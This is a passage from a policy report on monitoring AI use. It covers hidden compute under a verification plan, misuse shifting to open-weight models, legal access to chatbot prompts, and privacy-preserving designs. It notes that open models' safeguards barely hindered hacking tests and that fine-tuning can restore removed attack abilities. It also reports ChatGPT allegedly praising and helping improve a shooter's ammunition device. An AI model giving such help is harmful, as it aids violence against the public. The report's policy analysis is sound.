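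Scher and Thiergart see more promise in guarding model weights. If the weights can't leave their data centre, inspectors who watch the building closely can account for every copy. This could work for Claude or GPT-6, but it's too late for any model whose weights are already public.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much of the world's AI computing power would escape monitoring under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the project's main estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. The low end of the project's 80% range is 0.1% hidden.

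Both figures assume extensive cooperation between the United States and China, which would jointly control the supply of new chips and station auditors in the factories. They would trace old chips through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, then move them to licensed sites. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use.

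Chip smuggling despite export controls is a reason to doubt the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The comparison is imperfect because those chips evaded American controls rather than a joint search that included China. The Chinese government could probably find most of them if it kept its word, but if it wanted a secret reserve, it would already have chips missing from the official sales records.

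Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips is a lot of computing power. If 660,000 chips are 3%, the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s, and 0.1% of that is 22,000. Gathered in one place and running at half speed, those 22,000 could reach the threshold of MIRI's training ban, 10²⁴ operations, in about 25 hours. Used for inference at the speed in Cankaya's estimate, they could produce 2 billion tokens a minute, a third of the rate at which OpenAI's whole developer platform processed tokens in 2025.

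Plan A can tolerate this because it is meant to stop a rival from secretly building superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a state with 1.5% of its computing power hidden would need more than a decade to build one. It also warns that if better chips and algorithms ever make it possible to train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment, an agreement between distrustful states will no longer work. The same 1.5% would be much more troubling under a treaty that banned particular uses, since helping to plan one attack takes very little computing power.

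### Pushing misuse out of sight, or buying time

Critics of partial coverage argue that the record would fill up with harmless conversations while dangerous ones moved to unmonitored models. Someone planning a crime has a strong reason to switch, while someone asking about their medicines stays with the chatbot they know.

Some attackers seem to no longer depend on ordinary chatbots. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports Google's finding that some have begun building automated systems that carry out large parts of a break-in. Google says that running AI on breached networks helps them stay hidden. This doesn't show that monitoring drove them to do so, since automation appeals to attackers anyway.

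Price is another reason to switch to open models. In AISI's tests, one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that such models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Spam and romance fraud also fit that description. Many people who switch will still rent the model from a hosting company, so a record could exist, but it would be spread over many small firms with different rules.

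Yet the hacktivist, the dating studio and the propaganda teams all used closed models from companies that were known to look for misuse. Some offenders evidently stayed because these models were convenient and good. These cases can't show how many others had left, because Anthropic and OpenAI can only report on people who stayed. Leaving isn't evidence of guilt, since a law firm may choose a private server to keep its material confidential, which is also why the ARC Prize Foundation refused to hand over its test questions.

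Supporters of monitoring the strongest models accept that weaker ones will go unmonitored, but they hope to gain time. AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual gap of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

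Time to prepare helps only if people use it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by releasing fixes faster. Hospitals will find it harder to respond quickly because they have old equipment and few technicians, and a few months is very little time to prepare for a new biological weapon.

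Developers of open models can also reduce the danger before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks. This protects against casual misuse without recording anybody, but people who have the weights may restore some of that ability through further training. It also makes the model less useful to defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

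The case for buying time is stronger for new and dangerous abilities than for fraud or propaganda, which open models can already be used for. It also supports a much smaller record than a log of all AI use. A provider would need to keep extra records only for models clearly ahead of anything people can download, and could stop once an open-weight model had the same dangerous abilities. Fable 5 has already reached that point in general ability, and will reach it in hacking ability in December 2026 or January 2027 if Epoch AI's gap of 6 to 7 months holds.

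## When police, courts and intelligence services can read prompts

If a company can read its customers' prompts, a court can usually order it to hand them over. The legal requirements depend on who is asking. In the United States, a detective who wants a suspect's chats normally needs a search warrant from a judge, but the newspapers suing OpenAI won a court order for 20 million conversations, from people not involved in the case, without a warrant. A company can also go to the police on its own initiative. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, victims' families sued OpenAI for not having done so.

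### A warrant for one suspect's chats

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. For most searches, police need a warrant. To get one, they must convince a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may look for. Chatbot prompts may fall under an exception called the third-party doctrine. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records the bank kept. Applied strictly, that reasoning would let police read a person's ChatGPT prompts without a warrant, because the user has already given them to OpenAI.

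In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to 127 days of phone location records, because the records revealed too much about a person's life and nobody who needs a phone really chooses to share them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), a briefing for lawmakers, found that federal courts had apparently not yet decided which approach applies to chatbot histories.

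The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to answering this question on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. The Court held that obtaining the suspect's records was a search, even though he had turned on the location feature himself and police received only two hours of data. It compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

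A chat log looks more like a document than a location trail does, so the comparison helps chatbot users. But Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because its holding concerns location. They pair it with *Warshak*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision that required a warrant for emails stored by a provider. The government's best reply is probably that people type prompts deliberately, whereas a phone records its location automatically. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, Justice Barrett found even Chatrie's location data "voluntarily disclosed to Google".

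Users of agents may have a weaker claim to privacy. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when data passes through several agents and plug-ins. These users also have more to lose, because agents connected to email and browsers may hold private messages, screenshots and login credentials (Abdalla 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*).

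In practice, police may need a warrant anyway because of a statute. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 sets different tests for different kinds of record. If it covers OpenAI, it would apply roughly like this to the woman who asked ChatGPT about her medicines:

| What police want | What they normally need | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and login times | A subpoena, often issued without a judge | That she has an account and when she used it |
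| Other records that don't reveal content | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance | More detail about her activity, but not her question |
| Prompts and answers | A warrant based on probable cause | Her question, the photograph and the reply |

The act covers "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services, terms that Congress wrote with email and rented computers in mind. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that AI companies fit at least one of these terms. Courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years, although no human is at the other end. The application for the first known ChatGPT warrant cited the act, which suggests that federal agents agree, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent who applied may have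 copied the wording from a template.

A ruling of 3 December 2026 makes the question less certain. OpenAI had cited the act as a reason to keep the Canadian shooter's chats sealed, but a federal judge in California found that the company had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This finding is narrower than a ruling that the act doesn't apply. If courts did rule that, the Fourth Amendment would still limit the police, but users would lose the act's general ban on providers disclosing the content of their messages.

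For now, users also depend on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police any content. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. The FBI nevertheless used a warrant to obtain one suspect's Grok prompts.

Investigators want chats because people often explain their intentions to a chatbot. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. In a vandalism case, police found that the suspect had asked about the consequences of smashing windscreens. They read those chats on his phone after he consented and gave them the passcode. When police get chats this way, it makes no difference whether the company insists on warrants.

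People seldom get a chance to object before a company complies with a demand for their records, but the defendant in *United States v. Kim*, a securities fraud case in Manhattan, did. In June 2026 he asked the court to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would reveal his defence strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until the court had decided. The court then refused to block the warrant but left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

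Investigators with a warrant can sometimes obtain a chat that the user has deleted. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the demand once, without a judge's approval. OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so a request that arrives before the chat is erased can preserve it.

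### A warrant for whoever typed the words

In 2025 an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting online with the unknown administrator of several sites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his exchanges with it. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. These exchanges allowed the agent to describe the administrator's ChatGPT account without knowing his name.

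That September, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that question on about 18 April and received the replies that the agent had copied. The warrant also covered internet addresses, login details and session histories for the month. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. In October, Forbes reported that the warrant was the first known federal one for a ChatGPT user's data.

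This was a reverse warrant, because investigators had the text and wanted to identify the user. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn nevertheless considers it properly limited, because the odd question and two long replies could hardly have matched an innocent stranger's account. But Pfefferkorn worries that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably find thousands.

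A broader warrant might begin with an arson at a shop and no suspects. Based on the three-step method that Google used for location warrants, the search could work as follows:

1. Police ask for every account that mentioned the shop's address in the previous two weeks.
2. The company searches its stored conversations and returns the matches without names.
3. Police discard the unlikely ones and get more information about the rest.
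4. The company identifies the users still on the list.

The number of people a search identifies depends on how unusual the search words are. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and police request a list of those who asked about a common type of lock. If one user in 100,000 had done so, the list would contain 8,000 accounts, nearly all belonging to people who had forgotten their keys or were curious. Each of these people might then have to explain a private conversation to a detective.

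Police have a serious case for reverse searches, which can solve terrible crimes when other leads have failed. In Denver in 2020, arsonists killed five members of a family in their home. Detectives had no suspects until they asked Google who had looked up the address, which led them to three teenagers. In Pennsylvania, a similar request led police to a serial rapist who had searched for a victim's address shortly before the attack. A ban on all reverse searches would protect everyone's privacy, but it would also have denied police these leads.

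The two states' supreme courts disagreed about the law. Colorado's court recognised a privacy interest in search history and told judges to examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude", because searches are a form of expression. Pennsylvania's court held in 2025 that the police had not needed a warrant, though it ruled before *Chatrie*. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected location warrants of this kind as general warrants, the open-ended permissions to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

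In *Chatrie*, the justices decided that police needed a valid warrant, but most left it to the lower court to decide whether the one they had was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have struck the warrant down because it let officers obtain more sensitive data at each later step without going back to a judge. The same objection would apply to steps 3 and 4 of the arson search.

The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticizes the lack of a federal law setting specific limits on reverse searches of AI systems. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposes banning all reverse searches by default, with an exception at first only for location warrants. To get one, police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that they needed the search, and the law would cap the number of people they could identify. Reverse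 searches of prompts would stay banned unless Congress added an exception for them. Lawmakers adopting the plan would have to decide whether the ban should cover a request as precise as the Sherlock Holmes warrant, which sought a single person.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to act without waiting for Congress. It believes the Constitution requires a warrant for access to chats. It asks companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, notify users before complying so that users can object, and regularly publish counts of demands, with bulk orders listed separately. Its examples of prompts that could expose people include questions about getting abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and leaving an abusive partner. It credits OpenAI with explicitly accepting the warrant requirement and thinks Anthropic could be more precise.

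Google's experience suggests that a company's resistance matters. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. It also fought a demand for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. That dispute began in 2023 and stayed secret until 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* described the unsealed records.

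An AI company could also make itself unable to comply, but only by not keeping text it can search, which is hard to reconcile with storing prompts to catch misuse. Deleting records after a fixed period is a partial compromise. A reverse warrant could cover years of consumer chats that users never deleted, but only the past month if the company keeps records for 30 days.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

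Civil litigants can obtain records without probable cause. In discovery, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge settles any objections. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and users' chats may contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles.

OpenAI was routinely deleting some of that evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered it to keep output it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes this as one in a series of orders balancing the publishers' need for evidence against privacy.

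A user objected that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". According to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Wang replied that it did not, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. Corynne McSherry of EFF warned that police and private litigants would soon want the same kind of records. In June, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If that is true, a sample of only the surviving chats would understate the infringement.

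The order affected individuals more than big institutions. OpenAI said at the time that it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or developers with zero data retention. It did affect the free and paid consumer versions, the Team product for small businesses, and developers on ordinary terms. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the data it had already preserved remained available to the court.

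The publishers then asked to see some of the logs, and in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reported. OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs, so this was at most one in a thousand. The publishers wanted so many because a smaller sample could miss rare copying. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced a news article, a sample of 20,000 would probably contain none, while 20 million would contain about 200. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) reports that the demand grew by another 108 million within three months.

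OpenAI had compared the request to one for secretly recorded phone calls. Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to the National Law Review. The Supreme Court was sceptical of similar reasoning in *Chatrie* five months later, but that decision limits government searches, so it doesn't directly help people outside a private lawsuit whose chats turn up in it.

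Removing names and limiting who may read the records reduces the harm. But someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may still be easy to recognise, and the people in the sample have no part in the dispute. The court's restrictions are better for users than public release, but they give much less privacy than most users probably expected when they pressed delete.

Smaller cases can expose a person more directly, because the other side knows whose chats they are. Christakis expects litigants to demand each other's chats in divorces and employment disputes. TechSpot quotes Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, who said a 15-year-old may confide in a chatbot without realising the words could appear in "a defense expert's report".

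### Preparing a defence with a chatbot

Some records can be kept out of court even when they are relevant. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between people and their lawyers, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff had to decide whether either rule covered a defendant's conversations with Claude.

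Bradley Heppner, a business executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare for meetings with lawyers. FBI agents found the conversations on devices they seized from his home, so Anthropic did not have to provide them. Judge Rakoff held that prosecutors could use the conversations. According to the law firm O'Melveny's account of his written opinion of 17 February, attorney-client privilege did not apply because conversations with Claude were not confidential, and they were not work product because no lawyer had told Heppner to have them.

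Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* stresses that Rakoff applied the ordinary rules of privilege rather than inventing new ones for AI. One problem for the privilege claim was that a provider's privacy policy may let it collect conversations, train on them or disclose them to others. A lawyer who uses a business service with stricter terms, or tells a client to use one, may therefore have a stronger claim to privilege.

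On the day Rakoff first ruled, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer could keep her ChatGPT conversations private as her own work product, according to *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*. In June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI on similar grounds, in a private lawsuit covered by The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). These decisions differ from Rakoff's but can be reconciled with it, because people who represent themselves do a lawyer's work, while Heppner had lawyers and used Claude without their direction.

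None of these rulings settles whether police need a warrant. A diary is not privileged either, and a prosecutor may read it to the jury, but officers still generally need a warrant to take it from someone's home.

### Foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court reviews the general rules for choosing targets, but no judge approves individual targets. If an American writes to a target, the government may collect that message too and later search for it without a warrant, as a news story reposted by Prophecy Update (2026) explains.

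The law has a very broad definition of the companies that must help. It includes the communication and computing services covered by the SCA, and other communication providers with access to messages in transit or in storage. In 2024 Congress added many other businesses with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. So if Pfefferkorn is right that the SCA covers AI companies, it would protect their users from police who lack a warrant, but the government would also have a stronger claim that these companies must assist with intelligence collection.

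On this reading, the government could probably collect the chats of a researcher in Lyon if it expected them to contain foreign intelligence. An American who talks only to a chatbot is not communicating with a foreigner, so Section 702 should not cover those chats. Agents make the boundary less clear, because if the Lyon researcher's agent reads an email from a colleague in Boston, the colleague's words become part of the prompt.

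Intelligence agencies have an interest in such records. AI companies have repeatedly found foreign spies and propagandists using their models, and an agency might recognise a name or a target that means nothing to the company. The text of Section 702 makes it plausible that agencies collect prompts, but the public doesn't know whether any agency has used it to read them. The government keeps its directives to companies secret and restricts what recipients may disclose. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 named Google and Microsoft as participants in the programme, but those documents predate chatbots such as ChatGPT.

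### When the company tells the police

In an emergency, a company can disclose messages without waiting for a legal demand. The SCA lets a provider give the government their content if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the government needs the content without delay. This exception doesn't require disclosure, so the company's staff decide.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a British Columbia teenager's account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user, but did not contact police because they saw no sign of imminent planning, according to *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, a New York Times article in The Star. The user opened another account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and finally herself.

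OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time before staff may conclude that violence could be imminent. The company said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. Police might have found nothing they could act on. But without a report, they had no chance to combine the messages with information that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. This is the best argument for earlier referral, and it depends on someone at the company having read the chats.

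British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging it should have warned the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. California's Supreme Court imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists in the 1970s, in a case about a patient who had killed a woman after telling a therapist he intended to. But a therapist knows the patient and usually knows who is in danger, while an AI company has messages from hundreds of millions of people, many of whom are writing fiction or venting.

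The victims also needed the chats to make their case. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them. Mother Jones magazine later published excerpts in which ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and explained how to improve it. If the excerpts are accurate, the chats are evidence about OpenAI's product as well as a missed warning.

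The ruling on sealing therefore matters to the families. On 8 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chats but kept instructions for explosives and other weapons sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law in arguing for secrecy, but the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. The privacy interest was also unusual because the user was dead and newspapers had already published many of the messages.

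The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 is making a related argument in a Florida court, that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked free speech, a defence the widow disputes, as Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Claiming ignorance is harder in the Canadian case, where staff had reviewed the account. Making liability depend on what a company knew may give companies a reason to look less closely, while holding them responsible for threats they should have found may lead them to report far too many people.

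Referrals sometimes work as intended. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend, and OpenAI told the FBI. Local police identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages. Her interest in the disclosure was at least as strong as the user's interest in privacy, and she could not have requested a warrant for chats she didn't know existed.

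Other referrals could bring armed officers to the door of someone who posed no danger. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one example of what is at stake. Flags for rare dangers are mostly false before human review, so the quality of that review matters a great deal. Christakis notes that outsiders know almost nothing about what criteria the companies use, how many users they report or how often they are wrong.

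British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). A legal duty to report threats would take the decision away from company staff, but legislators would still have to define a threat clearly enough for software and reviewers to recognise one. A much lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025, which missed a killer, would lead companies to report many harmless users to the police, such as novelists and unhappy teenagers.

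### Demands from other countries

Police outside the United States must meet their own country's legal tests, but they often need records from an American company. Lee (2026) describes the Canadian rules in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*. An officer who reasonably suspects an offence does not need a judge's approval to require a company to preserve data. To obtain the data, police need a production order, which requires a judge or justice to find reasonable grounds to believe that an offence has occurred and that the records will provide evidence of it. Lee thinks the Canadian constitution probably protects chatbot conversations, though no appeal court seems to have decided the point.

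Those rules don't guarantee that a company in California will comply. If the SCA covers the company, the act generally stops it from giving message content directly to a foreign government. The foreign police must then ask US authorities for help under a treaty, which can take months. Police can avoid this process if their country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The emergency exception also offers a faster way when someone's life is at risk. The December ruling leaves it uncertain whether the act's restrictions apply to ChatGPT.

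Regulators can meet similar resistance. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October 2026 the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A privacy regulator may need to examine a company's decisions, and perhaps some of the chats behind them, to judge whether the company handled personal information properly.

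Users may welcome such obstacles when the foreign government wants to punish a dissident but resent them when it is investigating a murder. To separate these cases, treaties require judges or officials in both countries to examine the request. Companies that answer foreign demands directly have to make that judgement themselves.

### What the published counts leave out

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and about half as many in the previous six months, according to the one-page transparency reports that Pfefferkorn examined. Those numbers are small for such a widely used service, which suggests that few police forces had thought to ask. They predate the 2025 warrant that showed investigators what OpenAI could provide. Police sent Google many more location warrants once they learned that the company would comply.

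Such a total is also a poor measure of how many people governments have investigated, because a request may cover a single account or, if it is a reverse warrant, make a company search everyone's conversations. Separate rules limit the disclosure of national security demands. The 20 million chats in the copyright case came from a civil order, and OpenAI chose to make its report to the FBI in Florida, so neither resulted from a government request for data.

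Better figures would also help police and victims. If companies published how many threats they reported, how many reports led to an investigation and how many requests they refused, legislators could see whether companies were withholding urgent evidence. The companies would need police to tell them what happened after each report, which police may be unable to do while a case is open.

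## The case against, and designs for dividing access

A record of AI use can do harm before anyone misuses it, because people who know about it may stop asking questions. Later, officials may find new uses for the archive, its holder may gain power over the people in it, and thieves may steal it. Engineers and lawyers have proposed defences against all of these risks, usually by dividing access among several parties.

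### Questions people stop asking

The best evidence of self-censorship comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about US internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tracked 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. Readership had been growing before the leaks, then suddenly dropped by between 20% and 30%, depending on the comparison, and did not return to its earlier growth.

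Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government, then tracked the terms' popularity in 11 countries. In the United States, searches for the riskiest terms fell by about two points on Google's 100-point scale. In other countries, people also searched less for terms rated as personally sensitive, which suggests fear of surveillance can spread to subjects no government is looking for.

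Neither study could follow individual people, and other events may have affected the results. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 made terrorism a popular subject just before the leaks, so some of the later drop may be due to fading interest. Experiments avoid this problem. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, reminded some of 255 participants about government monitoring and then showed them a Facebook post about air strikes. Many of those who got the reminder became less willing to comment if they thought most people disagreed with them. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

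Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for chatbots, though OpenAI has the data for a good one. In May 2025, a court ordered it to keep deleted chats from consumer accounts but not from ChatGPT Enterprise. If, for example, questions about drug use had fallen by 3% among consumers and by 1% among Enterprise users, the order might explain the two-point difference. Businesses have been more open about limiting their use of AI, as when Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5.

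The effect could be larger on chatbot users than on Wikipedia readers, because a chat is tied to an account and reveals much more about the person. It could also be smaller, since companies already store consumer chats and people keep using the chatbots. Even a small effect could matter. If people asked chatbots 10 million questions a day about symptoms they were embarrassed to mention to a doctor, and monitoring deterred 2% of those questions, 200,000 would go unasked every day.

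### Checking a record without reading it

A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing what else is in it. The example comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), which uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Applied to AI use, software would search the prompts and disclose only a narrow result. The paper divides the task into five parts:

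- **Input privacy:** the software can work on the prompts without its operator being able to read them.
- **Output privacy:** whoever receives an alert can't use it to work out the rest of the conversation.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can tell that the alert came from genuine traffic, for instance by checking a commitment.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can tell that the approved program ran correctly.
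- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the program, or who receives its results, without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say.

Trask and colleagues explain why institutions find this difficult without special technology. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes bundled with other information. A driving licence shows a doorman the holder's address as well as their age, and an investigator checking whether the woman with two medicines is planning a poisoning would also learn about her illness. Society often appoints a trusted overseer to see all the information on everyone's behalf, but then somebody has to supervise the overseer.

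Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that stays encrypted, but it requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties so that none of them sees the data. It needs less computation but many more messages between the parties. Both are probably too slow for now to run a large classifier on every conversation, so confidential computing is more practical, provided that people trust the chip maker.

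Output privacy has an exact mathematical version called differential privacy. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a person's data as without it. For a simple count of users, software can achieve this by adding or subtracting a random number that averages about ten. If 40,000 people asked for help with job applications, the report might give 40,008, which is accurate enough. But if one person asked how to grow a dangerous virus, the report might give 12 or −6, and readers couldn't tell whether anyone had asked.

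Differential privacy suits statistics about how people use AI, but not a search for one dangerous user. A system that identifies a suspect can't give this protection to that suspect or to anyone it flags by mistake.

Automated review may also do little to reduce self-censorship, because people react to what they believe a system does. Few chatbot users could check a claim that only software reads their messages, and even if they believed it, some would worry about what the software was looking for. A government that punished criticism could use the same tools to find its critics while revealing nothing about anyone else. Trask and colleagues accept this and call their tools "morally agnostic".

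### New uses for old records

In 2015 Australia required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, but not the content, for two years. Supporters emphasised the need to fight terrorism and other serious crime, and Parliament let only about 20 agencies use the main procedure for obtaining the records. By 2018 the telecommunications industry's trade body had counted at least 80 other organisations asking for such data, including local councils. These organisations used powers to demand documents under older laws, and the new law had left those powers in place. In 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended ending this form of access.

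An agency with legitimate access can also start using the data for other purposes. FBI staff are allowed to search communications collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only for certain purposes. According to a court opinion released in 2023, they made about 278,000 improper searches over several years. They looked up people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

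AI prompts are at least as tempting, because they record what people were thinking about as well as whom they contacted. An archive kept to detect work on bioweapons would also contain evidence of tax evasion, illegal abortions and leaks to journalists. Once the text exists, a new search takes little effort, and each new use can sound reasonable by itself.

The usual answer is to limit by law what the records can be used for, as de Mello Barreto proposes, to delete them on schedule and to log every access. The Australian case shows that such a law should also override older powers to demand documents. Even then, the legislature can change the law after a frightening attack.

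Deletion gives firmer protection, since a new law can't bring back erased text. EFF wants privacy laws that minimise how much personal data companies collect and keep. If companies keep prompts for five years instead of 30 days, a government that bans something can search about 60 times as much history. But a deletion schedule alone doesn't guarantee that prompts will be erased on time, because a court can suspend deletion, as the New York judge did in OpenAI's case.

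Access logs showed auditors what FBI staff had looked up. A later software change probably helped reduce these searches. From 2021, staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, which had previously been included automatically. Searches about Americans fell from nearly 3 million that year to about 119,000 the next, though one large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure. An archive of prompts could copy this design by making reviewers state a reason before opening a conversation.

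An access log helps only if someone independent reads it. Anthropic's reviewers can't alter the log of which customer conversations they open, but customers have to rely on the company's assurance that someone checks whether the reviewers were justified in opening each one.

### One holder with everything

Even without a change in the rules, whoever holds an archive can use it against the people in it. A company could look up a critic, a rival or a politician who is drafting a bill about AI. An individual employee can also misuse it. US prosecutors allege that in 2015 a Twitter engineer looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, including those of dissidents. A jury convicted a former colleague of the engineer of acting as a Saudi agent.

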